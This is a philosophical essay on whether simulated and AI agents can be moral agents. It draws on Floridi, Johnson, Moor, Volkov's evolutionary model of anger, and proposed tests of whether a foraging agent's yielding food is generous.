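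Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is "never take food that a neighbour with less than 5 units could reach", an agent that always steps aside for such neighbours counts as good, whatever makes it do so. That may be a useful safety standard, but it leaves out the agent's reason for acting, which is usually what people mean when they call an agent "generous".

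Feeding a simulated rival helps someone only if the rival is the kind of thing that can be helped. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) gives even a data file some minimal moral value. He thinks a world in which a stone and a data file had been destroyed would be very slightly worse than an otherwise identical world in which they survived. On this view, a simulated rival's survival also matters a little. Readers who find that implausible can still say that an agent that feeds its rival behaves as a helpful agent would, but not that it has helped anyone.

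Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are not moral agents. She sets out five conditions for an action that we can judge morally:

1. The agent has mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. It does something outwardly.
3. Its internal states cause what it does.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that can be harmed or helped.

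Johnson thinks computers can plausibly meet all of these except the first. Even a change in the pixels on a screen counts as outward behaviour, so being simulated doesn't rule out our agent. But it lacks the intention to act. Johnson illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention, and he does so freely.

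In Johnson's view, random or unpredictable behaviour would not be enough, because we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability is like human freedom, which she admits is "somewhat mysterious". But this makes her condition very hard to apply, since no test could show that an agent in a grid world, or a person, met it.

Johnson doesn't regard computers as morally neutral. When an old landmine kills a child, nobody intended to kill that child, but the explosion still reflects the intentions of the people who designed the mine and the soldiers who laid it. She says the same of a program that learns better ways to infect computers, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". A designer who cannot foresee what the program will do is taking a risk. On this account, any credit for an agent that steps aside goes to the people who built and ran it.

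Floridi warns against excluding an agent from morality just because we can trace its behaviour to a designer. If neuroscience one day traced human behaviour to causes in the same way, that argument would leave no moral agents. He also separates responsibility from accountability. The parents of an adult murderer may bear some responsibility for how their son turned out, but they don't go to prison for his crimes. The warning counts against anyone who relies only on tracing behaviour to a designer, but it doesn't refute Johnson, who also relies on freedom.

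Moor (2006) distinguishes four grades of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent has consequences that matter morally, and an implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons about them, while full ethical agency involves consciousness and free will. A delivery robot designed to give way to people would be an implicit ethical agent. The utilitarian agents in Sugarscape are arguably explicit ethical agents, since they calculate everyone's gains before they move. An agent that steps aside only because it has learned that it always loses contested food isn't even an implicit ethical agent, since nobody designed the habit for safety.

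### Which morality does an evolutionary model explain?

Researchers who simulate the evolution of cooperation sometimes say they have explained morality or justice. In one standard model, two players each demand 3, 5 or 7 units of a 10-unit cake, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Strategies spread if they do better than average, and most starting populations end up with everyone demanding 5, which the modellers call fair.

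Volkov (2026) sets out the objections to this in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*. The philosopher Justin D'Arms complained that such models don't specify what they explain. If they explain altruistic behaviour, they don't yet explain morality, since bees behave altruistically and presumably are not moral. If they explain human morality, they leave out guilt and the attitudes people have towards wrongdoers. The models even make guilt seem redundant, since a player who demands too much loses units anyway. Philip Kitcher similarly objected that the models lack the "superstructure" of moral concepts.

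J. M. Alexander, who had built many such models, doubted that any model of this kind could do better. A programmer can label a strategy "punish", but the model still fits creatures that follow a rule without caring about wrongdoing. Alexander wanted to know why people "really punish", not why they act as if they did.

Volkov replies by choosing one definition of morality and showing how to model it. He adopts emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as anger and guilt. Psychologists often define an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do. Anger, for example, is triggered by unfair treatment and inclines people to correct the offender. A program can represent this kind of link.

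His small model puts two types of agent on a network, where they play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 units and mutual defection 2. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 1. One type is indifferent, while the other can get angry. In one setting, this is what happens when an indifferent agent defects against a cooperative agent of the angry type:

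| | Indifferent defector | Angry cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the game | 4 | 1 |
| Distress at being cheated | – | −1 |
| Harm from punishment | −2 | – |
| Satisfaction from punishing | – | +2 |
| Cost of punishing | – | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1.5 |

Without punishment, the totals would be 4 and 0. Anger therefore makes punishing worthwhile for the victim, and if punishment were certain, defecting would be worse than cooperating, which yields 3. In the model, punishment is only probable, and becomes more likely the more satisfaction it brings.

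In another setting, some agents of the angry type kept defecting. Volkov still counts a population of only this type as moral in the emotionist sense, because that definition depends on what influences an agent's choices, not on the choices themselves. People, too, can feel guilty and still do the wrong thing.

Volkov calls his own model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger. He concedes that it leaves out what emotions feel like, and that emotionism gets some cases wrong, such as the shame of tripping in front of someone attractive. He aims only to refute the claim that no interesting kind of morality can be modelled. His reply does that, at least for readers who accept that the most important part of an emotion is what it does.

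His definition also helps in judging other researchers' agents. On a functional view, the "remorse" in Kremer-Herman and Milkowski's simulations isn't remorse, because it never affects an agent's moves. The "guilt" that Mohammadi and Yavari gave to language models is a better candidate, because it made violations less likely.

But a model of anger need not be angry. Johnson makes this point about computers generally, distinguishing a program that represents moral thought from one that is an instance of it. Volkov's argument concerns what a model can represent and explain, so one can accept it without believing that the agents on his network have morals. If our agent stepped aside because its rival's hunger triggered a mechanism, the program could be a good model of sympathy, but whether the agent sympathised would still be an open question.

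### What would make stepping aside generous

People usually call an act generous when it responds to another's interests and the giver accepts a loss for the other's sake. Researchers can test for both conditions, leaving aside whether the giver has inner experience.

To test whether the agent responds to the rival's interests, we can vary how much food the rival has in store. If the agent gives way in 90 of 100 meetings when the rival has 2 units left, and in 88 when it has 40, the rival's need makes little or no difference. If the figures are 90 and 15, it makes a large difference. But the agent may have learned that hungry rivals attack, so we should repeat the test with rivals that cannot attack. We can rule out many foragers without running the test, because they cannot sense another agent's stores.

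The agent must actually give up something by leaving the contested food. It gives up nothing if it sees a richer cell behind it, or if it would have lost the food anyway because the program lets its rival move first. Walling the rival off from the food, as before, can help to show whether the agent accepts the loss for the rival's sake.

A utilitarian Sugarscape agent could pass both tests. Suppose it would gain 4 from the food and only 1 from the next best cell, while a starving neighbour would gain 6:

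| Situation | Total if the agent eats | Total if it steps aside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour can reach the food | 4 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Steps aside |
| Neighbour is walled off | 4 | 1 | Eats |
| Neighbour is full and would gain 1 | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Eats |

The Sugarscape agent gives up 3 units only when the neighbour benefits enough, so calling it generous accurately describes how it chooses. By contrast, the food-sharing robots that Waibel and colleagues evolved were altruists only in the biological sense. Johnson would still object that the Sugarscape agent intends nothing, and a critic who thinks generosity requires caring about someone would want evidence that the agent does more than calculate.

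A toddler who gives away a biscuit can be generous without any idea of what people owe each other. But moral values, which concern how others ought to be treated, require an understanding of such norms. Brey (2014) lists three features that philosophers usually expect of a moral agent: it can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it is responsible for what it does.

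An agent may be responding to norms if it objects when another agent takes food from a starving neighbour, even though it loses nothing itself. It might use energy to stop the thief, or refuse to share with the thief later. But a programmer can also write that reaction as a rule, and an agent can learn it if punishing thieves protects its own food.

Responding to a norm is also different from responding to past punishment. If the community dropped its rule, Lasquety-Reyes's temperate agents would go on refusing food until enough new experiences had changed their scores. Someone who understood the rule could change their behaviour as soon as they heard that it no longer applied, without any new reward or punishment.

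Of the agents described here, only language models can understand such an announcement. They also readily adopt norms given in a prompt, as in the hunter-gatherer society of Zhou and colleagues. A language model that steps aside because of a rule in its prompt that the hungry eat first is responding to a norm. To find out whether it is committed to that norm, we would have to test it with prompts that omit the norm or tell it to take the food.
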